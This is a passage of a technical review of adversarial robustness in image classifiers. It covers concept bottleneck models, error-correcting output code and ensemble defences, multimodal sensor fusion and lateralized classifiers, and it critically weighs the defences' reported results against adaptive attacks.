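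distance = (lead of the current species over the target) / ‖w_t − w_y‖

For example, if one species leads another by 2 and the difference between their weight vectors has length 4, an attack must move the attribute scores a distance of 0.5 to close the lead. The most efficient attack changes each attribute's score in proportion to the difference between the two species' weights for that attribute.

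Sridhar trained a model on 15 of the CUB species with all 312 attributes. The average distance was 0.46, which is a change of 0.026 in each attribute score if spread evenly. An attack of this size could change the predicted species without moving any clear yes or no close to 0.5, which is the danger that leakage creates.

The proposed defence, SPECTRA, adds a term to the training loss that rewards a larger distance:

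−log( 1 + distance² )

The table shows how the results change with the weight of this term.

| Weight of the term | Accuracy | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36,764,692 |

Sridhar summarises the defence as raising the distance from 0.46 to over 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2% of the original. These two results come from different rows: at a distance of 4,249.58, accuracy is more than ten points lower. The setting that Sridhar recommends, 0.083, lowers accuracy by two points and gives a distance of only 14.30.

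The larger distances can't be the true distances to another label. Every score lies between 0 and 1, so two lists of 312 scores can differ by at most √312, or 17.7. A model that correctly labels 61.6% of pictures from 15 species must return several different labels, so any picture's label can be changed by replacing its scores with those of some other picture. The true distance to another label is therefore below 17.7 for every picture. Even 14.30 is suspicious, because it equals a complete reversal of 204 of the 312 attributes, and two birds are unlikely to differ that much.

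The method of calculation may explain this. To account for all 15 species, Sridhar's algorithm finds the scores at which the target beats every other species by the same tiny margin. An attacker only needs the target to win, which can take a far smaller change. Training against the algorithm's figure could therefore make the change it calculates much larger without moving the real decision boundary much. In that case, SPECTRA's improvement would be specific to this formula, much as the protection from gradient masking is specific to one kind of attack.

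The attacker also has to work through the image. If L is the most that the scores can change per unit of pixel change, then

pixel change needed ≥ distance / L

Sridhar uses this inequality to argue that hardening the attribute layer also protects the image. The inequality is correct, but L can be very large for a network without adversarial training, and then even a real distance of 14 would guarantee very little. The study shows two albatross pictures on which pixel attacks fooled the original model but not SPECTRA. It doesn't report accuracy under pixel attack for the whole test set, or any results for a single network without attributes.

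### Latent space and concept space

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, directly compared an attribute-based classifier with a single network. They attacked an image-generating network, rather than the pixels or the classifier's attribute layer, and passed its pictures to both classifiers.

The generator starts from a latent code, a list of numbers with no individual meaning. The set of all such codes is the latent space. A small change to the code changes the picture smoothly, and may alter the bird's pose, outline and background together. Partway through, the generator has a layer of named settings (15 for birds), each marking an attribute as present or absent. The possible combinations of these settings form the concept space. Changing one setting makes the generator draw a bird with a different attribute.

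Suppose the generator draws a bird that both classifiers label as a cardinal. A latent-space attack slightly changes the latent code, which might tilt the bird's head and darken the leaves behind it. A concept-space attack changes the concept settings, perhaps weakening the one for a red breast. In both cases the generator draws a new picture, and the attack succeeds if the classifier no longer labels it a cardinal.

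The monolithic classifier was a ResNet-50. The concept model used the same base network, frozen, with an attribute layer added afterwards. This method differs from all three of Koh and colleagues' training methods. The researchers used only pictures on which both classifiers initially agreed, so both have 100% accuracy before the attack.

The table shows the percentage of bird pictures that kept their original label under APGD-CE, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. The smoothed versions apply randomized smoothing in the generator's latent or concept space instead of to the pixels.

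| Space attacked | Attack size | ResNet-50 | Concept model | ResNet-50, smoothed | Concept model, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 47.0% |
| Latent | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% | 16.5% | 33.5% |
| Concept | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% | 80.5% | 71.0% |
| Concept | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% | 58.5% | 55.5% |

The concept model resists latent-space attacks better and concept-space attacks worse. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say the attribute layer explains both results. It filters out variation unrelated to the attributes, which helps when an attack makes many small changes. But it also makes the label depend on the attributes, so an attack aimed at them has more effect.

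The differences are less certain than the explanation for them. If this test used 200 pictures, as the study's other bird experiments did, the three-point gap in the last row is six pictures and could easily be due to chance. The latent-space advantage is larger, but APGD-CE needs useful gradients, and the extra layer may make them less useful. Random latent noise, which needs no gradients, gave the concept model no advantage, since noise of size 0.1 changed 46.6% of its labels and 42.2% of ResNet-50's.

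Randomly reversing five of the 15 attributes changed 80.1% of the concept model's labels and 77.7% of ResNet-50's. The researchers tested nine differences between the models on birds, and only this one remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. A changed label is not always a mistake, because a bird with five different attributes may belong to a different species.

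The concept model has no advantage in the randomized smoothing certificates either. With latent noise of 0.10, the smoothed ResNet-50 kept 81.7% of the original labels with an average certified radius of 0.103, compared with 77.2% and 0.092 for the concept model. In concept space, the proof covered an average of fewer than 0.01 attribute reversals for both, so there was hardly a picture whose label either classifier could guarantee against the reversal of one attribute.

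Zhang, Hu and colleagues repeated the tests on RIVAL-10, which has ten easily separated object classes and 18 attributes. Latent noise hardly ever changed either model's labels, so the researchers made the task harder by adding ten classes similar to the originals. At one level of latent noise, 8.0% of ResNet-50's labels then changed, compared with 6.1% of the concept model's. The researchers conclude that attribute layers are most useful when classes resemble one another.

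Their results with another base network, DenseNet-161, do not fit that advice. On the same 20 classes, latent noise of size 0.3 changed 6.7% of DenseNet-161's labels and 10.0% of the concept model's. The choice of attributes also mattered. When the researchers instead added ten dissimilar classes and reversed ten attributes, the concept model was less stable than DenseNet-161 when they used 18 attributes (38.4% of labels changed, against 35.5%) but more stable when they used 27 (10.3% against 14.2%).

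### Why the earlier studies disagreed

Before this comparison, Rasheed and colleagues found that concept bottlenecks make a classifier more robust, but Sinha and colleagues found them fragile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that the two groups measured different things, using different attacks and tasks.

The first difference resolves most of the conflict. Rasheed and colleagues counted how often an attack changed the final label, and their concept models did better than standard networks under weak to moderate attacks. Sinha and colleagues deliberately held the label fixed and counted changed attributes. A model can easily keep its label while its attributes change, as the overlap of 0.20 on CUB shows. Sinha and colleagues also had no standard network for comparison, since such a network outputs no attributes for an attacker to erase.

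The generator tests show that the choice of attack can reverse a result even when the measure stays the same. They used only generated pictures, so they can't show which earlier results would hold for photographs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't replace pixel attacks and that models trained end to end may behave differently. Running AutoAttack on all three of Koh and colleagues' versions and on a standard network, and recording both the labels and the attributes, would be a more direct way to settle which results hold for photographs.

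## Votes among separately trained networks, on one image and across sensors

The attribute detectors in a concept bottleneck model usually share most of their layers. Engineers can instead train separate networks and combine their predictions.

Separate training gives little protection by itself. In a test on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive attack, 16 separate networks with the same task had 0% accuracy, and 16 with different tasks had 26.4%. Two published ensembles with reported accuracies of 48% and 57% fell to 0% and below 5% when other researchers attacked them. Networks that use different sensors can do much better, but only if the attacker can alter just one sensor's data and the combiner has learned to ignore the altered data.

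### Labels as code words

An ensemble is a group of networks that together produce one label. In the simplest kind, every network learns the same task and the majority vote decides the label. An error-correcting output code trains each network to answer a different yes-or-no question about the class. The idea comes from communications, where a sender adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can correct a few errors.

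Suppose a classifier has to tell cats, dogs, cars and lorries apart, and six networks answer the questions in this table. Each row is the code word for a class.

| Class | Animal? | Cat or car? | Cat or lorry? | Cat? | Dog? | Car? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lorry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

1. On an unaltered photograph of a cat, the networks output 111100, which is the cat's code word.
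2. An attack fools the first network, and the output becomes 011100. This differs from the cat's code word in one place, from the lorry's in two, from the car's in three and from the dog's in five. The combiner picks the nearest code word, so the label is still "cat".
3. The attack fools the second network as well, and the output becomes 001100. This is one place away from the lorry's code word and two from the cat's, so the label becomes "lorry".

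The Hamming distance between two code words is the number of places in which they differ. In this example, every pair is at least three apart. If the smallest distance in a code is d, the combiner can always correct up to (d − 1)/2 wrong answers, rounded down, which is one here.

Longer codes correct more errors, but not a much larger share of them. For M classes and N questions, a result known as Plotkin's bound limits the smallest distance:

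d ≤ (N/2) × M/(M − 1)

With ten classes, d is at most 0.56N, so a code is guaranteed to correct errors in at most about 28% of the answers. In a majority vote among networks with the same task, an attacker has to fool about half of them. A code therefore protects better than a vote only if asking the networks different questions makes them much harder to fool together.

The class label alone determines the answer to a question such as "cat or lorry?", which doesn't correspond to any visible feature. These systems therefore have modules but no richer labels than an ordinary classifier, so they are useful for testing what separate networks add.

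### A reported 57% and an adaptive attack

Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed codes as a defence. Their main systems consist of four networks that share no parameters, each answering a quarter of the questions. The combiner uses a graded version of the nearest-code-word rule. It scales each answer to between −1 and 1, scores each code word by how well the answers match it, and converts the scores into probabilities.

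The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 under PGD at an ε of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| System | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 86.4% | 7.0% |
| One network, 16-bit code | 86.6% | 9.9% |
| Separate networks, no code | 87.7% | 10.0% |
| Separate networks, 16-bit code | 88.8% | 51.5% |
| Separate networks, 32-bit code | 89.1% | 57.4% |
| Separate networks, 64-bit code | 89.6% | 60.1% |
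| One adversarially trained network | 87.1% | 47.0% |

Neither the error-correcting code nor the separate networks helped much alone, but together they seemed to beat adversarial training without lowering accuracy on clean images. Verma and Swami explained that a single network tends to get several bits wrong at once, which uses up the code's capacity to correct errors, and that separate networks do so less often.

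Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, suspected gradient masking because the system kept nearly 40% accuracy at an ε of 0.5. At that ε an attacker can turn every pixel the same mid-grey, so accuracy should have fallen to the level of guessing. Verma and Swami had taken the same accuracy curve as evidence against masking, because it fell steeply as ε grew.

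The cause appeared to be the combiner's arithmetic. The program squeezed each network's output into a narrow range, took a logarithm, converted the results to probabilities, and took another logarithm to compute the error. Rounding errors in these steps can ruin the gradients. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing step and the first logarithm and used a simpler measure of error, which reduced accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, started each search from five random points, and kept any successful adversarial input found during the search. Accuracy fell below 5%, compared with the 57% that Verma and Swami had reported.

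They also attacked an ensemble that Tianyu Pang and colleagues had trained for diversity, by rewarding the networks for spreading their remaining probability differently over the wrong labels. Pang's group had reported 48.4% accuracy at an ε of 0.01, against attacks of only ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Three attempts per image brought it to 7%, and adding a different kind of attack eventually brought it to 0%. The original attacks had stopped too early, and this time no gradient masking was involved.

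*Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) describes a related code-based system that trains all its binary classifiers jointly. The system was reportedly up to 17.4 points more accurate than Verma and Swami's method on attacked CIFAR-10 images. But most of the accuracy Verma and Swami reported disappeared under a better attack, so this gain is weak evidence of robustness to an informed attacker.

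### Why one search can fool several networks

Transfer helps an attacker fool an ensemble, because an adversarial example made for one network tends to fool others that learned from similar images. The networks' errors are therefore rarely as independent as KEMLP's theorem assumes.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) measured transfer among three detectors of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. The detectors came from different research groups, and each used the classifier or its internal features differently. The table shows how often an image made to evade one detector also evaded another.

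| Image made to evade | Evades Gong's detector | Evades Metzen's detector | Evades Feinman's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Transfer was strong in some directions and weak in others. Images that evaded Feinman's detector usually failed to evade the other two, so an attacker relying on transfer would do badly if they started with Feinman's.

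The second property is that a white-box attacker doesn't need transfer. If the combiner is differentiable, or if the attacker can replace it with something that is, one search can work on every component together. He and colleagues combined the three detectors by taking the highest of their alarm scores:

D(x) = max( D₁(x), D₂(x), D₃(x) )

The attack then searched for an image that fooled the classifier while keeping D below the alarm level. Fooling an undefended network took an average ℓ₂ change of 0.11, and fooling the combination took 0.18, which is about 60% more but still invisible.

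A simple calculation shows why the increase is so modest. Suppose each of n networks changes its answer once its score falls by 1, and each score falls fastest along one particular direction of pixel changes. If all the networks share that direction, a change of size 1 fools them all. If their directions are at right angles, the attacker can move a distance of 1 along each, and the total size of the change is

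√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √n

Fooling sixteen networks with completely unrelated weaknesses would therefore take a change only four times as large as fooling one. With a 16-bit code, fooling about four networks may be enough, which would lower the factor to two. Ordinary networks that each fail at 1/255 would still fail together well below the usual limit of 8/255. The attacker faces a harder problem only if the directions partly oppose each other, so that fooling one network raises another's confidence in the correct answer. Real networks aren't linear, so this is only a rough guide.

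He et al. attacked two more combinations whose designers had chosen the parts to complement each other. One, feature squeezing, runs a single classifier on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. On handwritten digits, evading the combination took an average change of 4.76, compared with 3.86 for colour reduction alone and 1.38 without a defence.

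On CIFAR-10 the combination seemed easier to fool than colour reduction alone. The average change that fooled it was 0.60, compared with 0.95 for colour reduction. But an image that gets nearly the same wrong answer from all three versions also fools the colour-reduced one, so the smallest change that fools colour reduction must average well below 0.95. All these averages are upper limits, because the search can miss smaller changes that work.

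The other combination is closer to a modular classifier. It has one network for all ten digits and 20 specialists for subsets of them, such as the digits that a network under attack most often confuses with a 3. When the relevant specialists all agree on a digit, the system labels the image with confidence, and it can reject any other image. He and colleagues were able to alter every image they tried so that the specialists agreed on a wrong digit chosen in advance. On average, they had to change the images 81% more than they did for a single network.

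### What separation adds

In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) tested the effect of separating the networks in code-based systems. In some systems, groups of four networks shared their early layers. In others, pairs shared them, or every network was fully separate. For comparison, they trained ordinary ensembles whose members all had the same ten-class task.

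The attacks included 200-step PGD on versions of the systems without the operations that can mask gradients. The last column gives each system's accuracy on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images under the most successful attack against it, at ε = 0.031.

| System | Clean | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 6 separate networks, same task | 89.9% | 0.0% |
| 16 separate networks, same task | 90.9% | 0.0% |
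| 16-bit code, layers shared by four | 88.5% | 1.4% |
| 16-bit code, layers shared by two | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| 16-bit code, fully separate | 85.8% | 26.4% |
| 32-bit code, layers shared by four | 89.2% | 3.3% |
| 32-bit code, layers shared by two | 88.6% | 11.7% |
| 32-bit code, fully separate | 86.6% | 25.0% |

Separation clearly matters here, because dividing the shared layers raised accuracy from 1.4% to 26.4% with the same 16-bit design. But it wasn't enough alone, since the 16 separate networks with the same task kept none of their accuracy. Giving each network a different question seems to be needed too, although the comparison doesn't fully isolate that effect. The code-based networks also trained for longer and with a different measure of error, and their combiner limits how much any one network can contribute.

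Doubling the number of fully separate networks from 16 to 32 did not help. This fits the limit on error-correcting codes, because both versions can correct errors in just under a quarter of their networks' answers.

The 26.4% is higher than the rough calculation above suggests. The binary questions may make each network harder to fool, or the attacks may have missed some adversarial examples. Targeting every wrong label in turn, as Tramèr and colleagues did, might lower the figure. Even if it is accurate, it is far below the 75.28% that the best adversarially trained network keeps at almost the same attack size. The ensemble also needs 16 networks, and its clean accuracy is five points lower than that of an ordinary ensemble of the same size.

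Philippon and Gagné also combined codes with adversarial training. They argue that attacking the whole ensemble during training is wasteful, because the attack succeeds after fooling about a quarter of the networks and the rest train on images that don't challenge them. They therefore attacked each network separately, and report that this improved robustness further.

### Training networks to have different weaknesses

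Designers can train the networks not to share weaknesses. Pang's group used a diversity term that applied to the networks' outputs. Two later methods act on the weaknesses more directly.

*DVERGE* (2020) introduced a method that uses each network's weaknesses to train the others. Take photographs of a cat and a car. The method changes the cat photograph slightly so that network 2's internal features resemble those it has for the car. To a person, the picture still shows a cat. Network 1 then learns to label this picture "cat", so that it doesn't depend on the pattern that misleads network 2. If x̃ⱼ is an image of class y altered in this way for network j, network i minimises

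the sum, over all other networks j, of its label error on (x̃ⱼ, y)

According to *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023), the original formula also included the error on unaltered images, but the method omits this term in practice. Every network therefore trains on images altered to mislead its neighbours. This is close to adversarial training with attacks made against other networks, so any resulting robustness can't be credited simply to having several networks.

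*TRS* (2021) works on the gradients. Its training loss is the average label error of the networks plus an average penalty over all pairs of them:

loss = average label error + average penalty for each pair of networks

The penalty discourages two networks from having similar gradients and encourages each to be smooth, meaning that its output changes gradually as the image changes. Both parts are needed because a gradient describes a network only near one image. If the networks' outputs change sharply a short distance away, two networks with different gradients at the original image may still fail on the same altered image.

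Three networks form three pairs, but 16 form 120, so this kind of training takes a lot of computation for large ensembles. The networks also have to train together, so engineers can't replace one without retraining the rest, and the system loses one of the practical advantages of being modular.

Both methods address transfer, so they should help most against an attacker who works from a copy of one network. It is less clear how much they help against a white-box attacker. By the rough calculation above, even perfectly unrelated gradients would only double the size of the change needed to fool four networks. The smoothness term could help more because it limits how fast each network's output can change, but a single network can also be trained to be smooth.

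### One network used as an ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) made the most ambitious recent claim for an ensemble in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Their main system is a single ResNet-152 whose layers act as the members. They observed that when an attack makes the network label a dog as a car, the features in its earlier layers still mostly indicate a dog, so they trained a small classifier on each of several layers and combined the results.

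The network receives each image at four resolutions at once, from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. An attacker has to find a change that works at every resolution despite the randomness.

The combiner, CrossMax, prevents one overconfident member from deciding the label. In this example, an attack on a cat photograph has made the third of three members give "car" an enormous score.

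| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Member 3, fooled | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Average | 3.7 | 1.7 | 10.7 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −2 | −4 |

Averaging the scores gives "car". CrossMax first subtracts each member's highest score from all its scores, so that every member's top class gets 0. The third member's scores become −30, −30 and 0. CrossMax then subtracts each class's highest score from all the scores for that class, and takes the median for each class. The result is "cat", and an attacker would have to fool a second member to change it. When combining the layers of one network, Fort and Lakshminarayanan use one of the highest values instead of the median.

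They reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without any adversarial training. With some adversarial training, the figures rose to about 78% and 51%, which would beat the 75.28% and 44.78% of the best monolithic classifiers. In their test on ten separately trained networks, CrossMax kept 17 times as much accuracy on CIFAR-10 as standard averaging did under two of AutoAttack's standard attacks at 6/255.

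Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the system with the published code and attacked it at 8/255. They first checked whether AutoAttack was reliable on it. In one check, they replaced the network's last layer so that an adversarial example was certain to exist near every image. The original attack code found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to establish robustness.

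The table shows how accuracy fell on 100 test images as they strengthened the attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different measure of error | 11.3% | 13.8% |
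| Best of two attack methods | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Attackers got around CrossMax by replacing it with a plain average, attacking that version, and running the resulting images through the real system. This lowered accuracy by 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 points on CIFAR-100. CrossMax had been hindering the search for adversarial images more than it had been correcting errors. The attackers then averaged gradients over many random draws, which helped the search cope with the noise.

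The first version of this evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the attack had broken the size limit. It ran in up to 20 rounds, each of which could add another change of 8/255, so the total could reach 160/255. The table gives the corrected results. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program, which would have caught the mistake.

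Fort also attacked a stronger version of the system within the limit and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This is higher than 13.6%, but less than half of either the original claim or the best adversarially trained result. Independent researchers have tested only the version with published training code, so the larger models with adversarial training could score higher under attack.

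Fort argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures. He showed a lecture audience two altered pictures with a short list of possible labels, and most people chose the same labels as the network, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. Two pictures are too few to show how common this is. Bartoldson and colleagues found something similar in about a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 images, which would explain only a small part of a fall from 62% to 11%. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found that only some of their changes looked like the new class.

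### Networks with separate sensors

The members of each ensemble above share one image, so every change the attacker makes reaches all of them. Separate sensors remove that advantage because a change to a camera image can't alter a laser scan.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested systems with three sources of data, of which the attacker could alter one. They used three benchmarks:

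- KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, where the task is to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists from a camera image, a LiDAR depth map and a depth map computed from two camera views
- EPIC-Kitchens, a set of videos from cameras that people wore while cooking, where the task is to name the action from the pictures, the motion and the sound
- MOSI, a set of filmed reviews, where the task is to judge the speaker's opinion from the video, the sound and the words.

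Separate sensors are not enough without a suitable way to combine them, and ordinary methods failed badly. On KITTI, a system that combined the features from all three sources scored 93.5 out of 100 for cars, but fell to 14.3 when the attacker changed only the camera image. Averaging the outputs of three separate networks did no better, at 12.6. One source can produce such extreme values that it outweighs two correct ones, as the fooled member does in the CrossMax example.

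### Finding the odd one out

The defence adds a small network that compares the features from the three sources and estimates which source, if any, disagrees with the others. It outputs four probabilities: o₁, o₂ and o₃ that the attacker has changed source 1, 2 or 3, and o₄ that all three are clean. The combiner contains four small networks, e₁ to e₄. Each of the first three leaves out one source, and the last uses them all. The result is

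output = o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + o₃e₃ + o₄e₄

Suppose an attack on the camera image gives o₁ = 0.90 for the camera, 0.03 and 0.02 for the other sources, and 0.05 for no attack. The network that ignores the camera then gets 90% of the weight. The remaining 10% goes to networks that use the camera, so extreme camera features could still distort the output somewhat, even after the system has correctly identified the attacked source.

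To limit this, Yang, Lin and colleagues trained the odd-one-out network and the combiner adversarially. In each round, they attacked the whole system through one source at a time and trained it to identify the altered source and still give the correct answer. They kept the three large networks that extract features from the sources frozen.

The table shows average precision for cars on KITTI. This measure rewards finding the cars and penalises false detections. The last row is for two-source systems that never receive the altered source, so it shows roughly the best score a system could achieve by ignoring that source.

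| System | No attack | Camera attacked | LiDAR attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features combined, ordinary training | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Outputs averaged, ordinary training | 93.6 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Best earlier defence | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out defence | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Attacked source left out | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

The defence lost three points on clean data and at most six more under attack. Results for pedestrians and cyclists were similar, though an attack on the LiDAR data reduced the score for pedestrians from 79.9 to 71.1.

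On EPIC-Kitchens, an ordinary system identified 30.2% of actions correctly, but fell to 0% when the attacker altered any one source. The defended system scored 31.4% without an attack, 16.8% with altered pictures, and 22.1% with altered motion or sound. On MOSI, where the task is to judge whether an opinion is positive and guessing gives 50%, the defended system scored 82.0% without an attack and between 66.1% and 73.2% with one.

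Accuracy depends on how much the sources overlap. On KITTI, all three sources record the same scene, and the odd-one-out network identified the altered one 94 to 98% of the time. In a kitchen, you can't tell much about what someone's hands are doing from the sound of running water, so a mismatch is weaker evidence of an attack. On kitchen clips, the network identified the altered source 73 to 89% of the time and recognised only 67% of unaltered clips as clean.

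On KITTI, robust training updated only the odd-one-out network and the combiner, which have 6.8 million parameters, or about 3.3% of the total. The other networks, with 201.1 million parameters, stayed frozen. The trained share was under 5% on MOSI but about 65% on EPIC-Kitchens, where the trained parts were larger than the frozen ones.

The attacks in these tests were adaptive, since the attacker knew the whole system, including the odd-one-out network. But PGD ran for only ten steps, and Pang's ensemble had wrongly appeared robust under an attack of the same length. A longer attack would probably lower the scores, but it would still be limited to one source, leaving the system two unaltered ones to use.

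### When one attack reaches two sensors

The sources on KITTI are less separate than assumed in the test. The stereo depth map comes from camera images, so someone who changed what the cameras record could alter two of the three sources. The motion data on EPIC-Kitchens likewise comes from the video. Yang, Lin and colleagues digitally altered one source at a time, which would require access to the data inside the system.

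An attacker outside the car has to work with physical objects. Stickers hardly affect LiDAR, so using separate sensors should help against stickers. But Chandrasekaran and colleagues digitally altered scans of road signs and found that small changes in depth can make a LiDAR classifier report the wrong shape. An attacker could try to design an object that misleads the LiDAR network with its shape and the camera network with its appearance. This would be harder than altering pixels, because the object would have to work on both sensors from many distances and angles.

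Yang, Lin and colleagues leave physical attacks, and attacks on several sources at once, to future work. Their defence depends on most sources being unaltered. With only two sensors, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust. With three, an object that misled two of them in the same way could make the combiner treat the correct one as the outlier and discard the only reliable data.

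## Networks divided into modules, and part detectors inside undivided ones

Networks that receive the same image can divide the work on it. In a lateralized classifier, some networks detect parts of an animal, such as its beak, while others process the whole image. In another design, each module undoes one kind of damage to the image, such as blur.

Both designs mostly beat undivided networks in their designers' tests. But the tests of the lateralized classifiers used weak attacks, none aimed at the complete system, and the other study included no attacks. Undivided networks also develop part detectors during training, and these don't stop an attack either.

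### Separate networks for the parts and the whole

Lateralization is the division of labour between the two halves of a brain. In vertebrates, the left half tends to process details and the right half the overall pattern. Siddique, Browne and Grimshaw (2020), in *Lateralized learning for robustness against adversarial attacks in a visual classification system*, applied the idea to classifying images. *Lateralization in Agents' Decision Making* (Siddique, Browne and Grimshaw, 2023) describes a system that tells cats from dogs in two phases.

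The first phase has five neural networks. Three detect the eyes, nose and mouth, and two classify the face and the whole image. Each outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, which the system treats as negative for a cat and positive for a dog. The system adds the part results into one total and the face and whole-image results into another. If the totals have the same sign, it returns the corresponding label and stops.

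If the signs differ, the second phase runs. It uses the first phase's networks to cut out the parts and the face, then describes each piece with two traditional methods, HOG and SIFT, which record the directions of edges. Sets of learned rules evaluate these descriptions. Another set uses the triangle formed by the eyes and nose, because a cat's eyes are usually closer to its nose than a dog's are. The system then adds the totals from both phases, and the sign of the sum gives the label.

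For one attacked picture of a cat, the first phase reported a cat's nose with 100% confidence and a cat's mouth with 99%, but the whole-image network leaned very slightly towards "dog", at 1.06%. The totals were −1.99 for the parts and +0.01 for the whole image, so the second phase ran. It rated the nose 96% cat and 4% dog, and the mouth 94% cat and 6% dog, which added about −1.8. The final sum was about −3.8, or "cat". The first phase's totals already summed to −1.98, so the second phase only confirmed the label here.

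Siddique and colleagues used more than 9,000 photographs of cats and 8,000 of dogs, and kept a fifth of them for testing. They compared the system with four ordinary networks: AlexNet, ResNet, SqueezeNet and VGG. One type of attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value by the full permitted amount in a single step:

altered image = x + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

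The other type was iterative and took several smaller steps. Each had a medium and a strong version. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| Images | Weakest ordinary network | Best ordinary network | Lateralized system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.24 | 99.37 | 99.80 |
| FGSM, medium | 85.91 | 94.68 | 98.34 |
| FGSM, strong | 55.22 | 77.61 | 81.06 |
| Iterative, medium | 88.24 | 97.44 | 99.59 |
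| Iterative, strong | 83.41 | 96.10 | 99.30 |

The thesis *Lateralized Learning to Solve Complex Problems* (Siddique, 2021) reports an advantage under attack of 2.15 to 25.84 points. The 25.84-point figure comes from a comparison with the weakest network. Against the best network for each attack, the advantage is only 2 to 4 points.

The attacks were also weak. AutoAttack reduces ordinary networks to about 0% accuracy, but the strong iterative attack left all four networks here with at least 83%. Siddique and colleagues don't name the network they used to compute the changes to the images. It may have been ResNet, which lost the most accuracy under both iterative attacks. If so, the other three networks and the lateralized system were tested only on images made to fool a different model.

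A related system recognises emotions from the mouth, eyes, nose and jaw as well as the whole face. Shehu, Siddique and colleagues (2021), in *Lateralized Approach for Robustness Against Attacks in Emotion Categorization from Images*, report that altered images lowered its performance by 11 to 48%, compared with 25 to 83% for VGG19, a single network.

### Two hundred bird species

With only two labels, the part networks and the whole-image network often agree by chance. *Lateralized Learning for Multi-Class Visual Classification Tasks* (Siddique, Browne and Grimshaw, 2023) extends the design to the 200 species in CUB, the bird dataset used to test concept bottleneck models.

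Eleven networks in the first phase detect parts such as the beak, wing and tail. One covers the face and another the whole image. The "beak" network outputs a species, whereas an attribute detector would output whether the beak is hooked or yellow. It also receives the whole image, so nothing restricts it to the beak.

The system adds up the part networks' probabilities for each species and scales the totals from 0 to 100. If the top species matches the whole-image network's prediction, the system returns it. Otherwise, the second phase cuts out the parts and classifies their HOG and SIFT descriptions with random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote. This gives three predictions, one from the part networks combined, one from the random forests and one from the whole-image network. If two match, the system returns that species. If all three differ, it adds their scores.

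For an attacked picture of a northern waterthrush, the part networks gave the correct species a score of 100. The whole-image network gave it 69.30 and a different species 100, while the random forests gave it 78.46 and a third species 100. Their top choices all differed, but the correct species won with the highest total score, 247.76.

The researchers computed all the altered images on ResNet50, the same type of network they used for the modules. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over ten splits of the pictures into training and test sets.

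| Images | ResNet | VGG | SqueezeNet | AlexNet | Lateralized system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 57.35 | 50.18 | 54.78 | 35.38 | 76.40 |
| FGSM, 50/255 | 15.08 | 15.83 | 19.40 | 15.85 | 41.28 |
| FGSM, 150/255 | 2.61 | 0.99 | 3.07 | 1.60 | 4.43 |
| Iterative, medium | 13.06 | 42.03 | 37.05 | 28.99 | 61.17 |
| Iterative, strong | 5.03 | 31.08 | 28.58 | 24.65 | 54.25 |

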